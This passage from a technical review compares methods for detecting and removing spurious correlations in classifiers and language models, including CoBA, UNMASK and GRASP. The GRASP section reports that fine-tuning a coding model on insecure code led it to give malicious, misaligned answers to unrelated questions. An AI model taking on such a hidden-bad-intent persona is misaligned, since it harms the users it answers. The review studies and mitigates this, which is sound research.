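CoBA replaces the single selector with a vote among several classifiers. Jin and colleagues treat words that are important to most of the classifiers as causal and words that are important to only a minority as suspect, and they keep the statements that contain suspect words.

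This rule fails for a shortcut that most classifiers share, which is likely when they all train on the same data. If most of them used "horror" as a sign of a negative review, CoBA would treat the word as causal and could remove it when rewriting a review to be positive, so the word would predict the label as well as before. For gender, the researchers supplied a word list instead of relying on voting. With that list, BERT's StereoSet score fell from 58.6% to 51.4%, close to the ideal 50%.

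*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose shortcuts. The language model reads unlabelled examples and writes small programs that test for patterns that should not matter to the task, such as a negation word in the hypothesis. *UNMASK* keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, then uses a language model to edit each one out without changing the meaning. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern. On MNLI, this test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

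Ravuru and Srivastava use the edits only to test the classifier. To correct it, they retrain its last layer on groups balanced by pattern and label, which raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. Their method relies on the language model to determine which features should not matter, so it is limited to shortcuts that the model can identify as such. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also describes automatic discovery, for image models, but it defines a spurious feature as one that rarely accompanies the class in an unbiased environment, so somebody must still know what such an environment looks like.

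### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, present GRASP, a method that changes how a language model learns from the existing examples instead of augmenting them. It addresses cases such as a model fine-tuned to write insecure code that then gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. In their account, the way people created the data is a confounder because it produced both the task (insecure code) and a persona (someone hiding bad intentions).

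Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. GRASP rests on three assumptions about these pushes:

- The spurious part has the same direction in every example and varies only in size.
- The task is complex, so its part is spread over many directions.
- The spurious part is much stronger than the task part, because the pretrained model did not expect the persona to accompany the task.

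Under these assumptions, the strongest single direction in the total weight change is close to the spurious one. Leaving out an error that shrinks with more data, the alignment between them is at least

1 − 2 / (k√r)

where k is the strength of the spurious part relative to the task part, and r is the number of task directions. An alignment of 1 is perfect. If k = 5 and r = 16, it is at least 0.9.

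GRASP fine-tunes the model once, finds this direction in each adapted layer, and discards the fine-tuned model. It then fine-tunes the original model again, subtracting the component along that direction from every update. The model keeps what it had already learned about the persona but cannot easily learn to rely on it more.

Ordinary fine-tuning made 59.1% of a 32-billion-parameter coding model's answers to general questions misaligned, or 4.0% when the researchers excluded incoherent answers. GRASP reduced both figures to zero. The model still wrote vulnerable code, as it was trained to do, in 92.3% of tests, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%.

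The third test used financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them by right-leaning writers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.34 to 0.47, while GRASP limited it to 0.40. The quality of financial advice, on a five-point scale, fell from 1.69 before fine-tuning to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

The researchers chose data sets that plausibly met their assumptions, but if the task itself produced the strongest and most uniform push, GRASP would block the task. They recommend that users inspect the direction and make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove it, which again requires someone who can recognise a spurious feature.

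### What each method needs

The table includes Ilse and colleagues' selection of augmentations by domain classifier for comparison.

| Method | Attribute list | Domain labels | Teacher | Main structural assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by domain classifier | No, but a list of augmentations | Yes | No | Domains differ only in spurious features |
| Causal effect regularization | Yes | No | No | The data determine each attribute's effect, at least roughly |
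| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | No | No | Yes | The generator can alter the spurious feature separately |
| Rationale-based augmentation | No | No | No | The selector usually picks causal words |
| CoBA | Only for gender | No | No | Most classifiers agree on causal words but not on spurious ones |
| UNMASK | No | No | A language model | A short program can detect the shortcut |
| GRASP | No | No | Optional check | The spurious push is uniform and stronger than the task |

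If a spurious feature is on no list and the teacher mistakes it for part of the class, causal effect regularization and counterfactual knowledge distillation will miss it. UNMASK will miss it too if the language model makes the same mistake. Rationale-based augmentation, CoBA and GRASP can still work, but only if their assumptions hold, which cannot be confirmed from the training data.

Their assumptions are also nearly opposite. Rationale-based augmentation and CoBA treat the signal most useful to models as causal, whereas GRASP treats the strongest uniform change from the pretrained model as spurious. An engineer who does not know the spurious feature has to decide which assumption is more plausible for their data.
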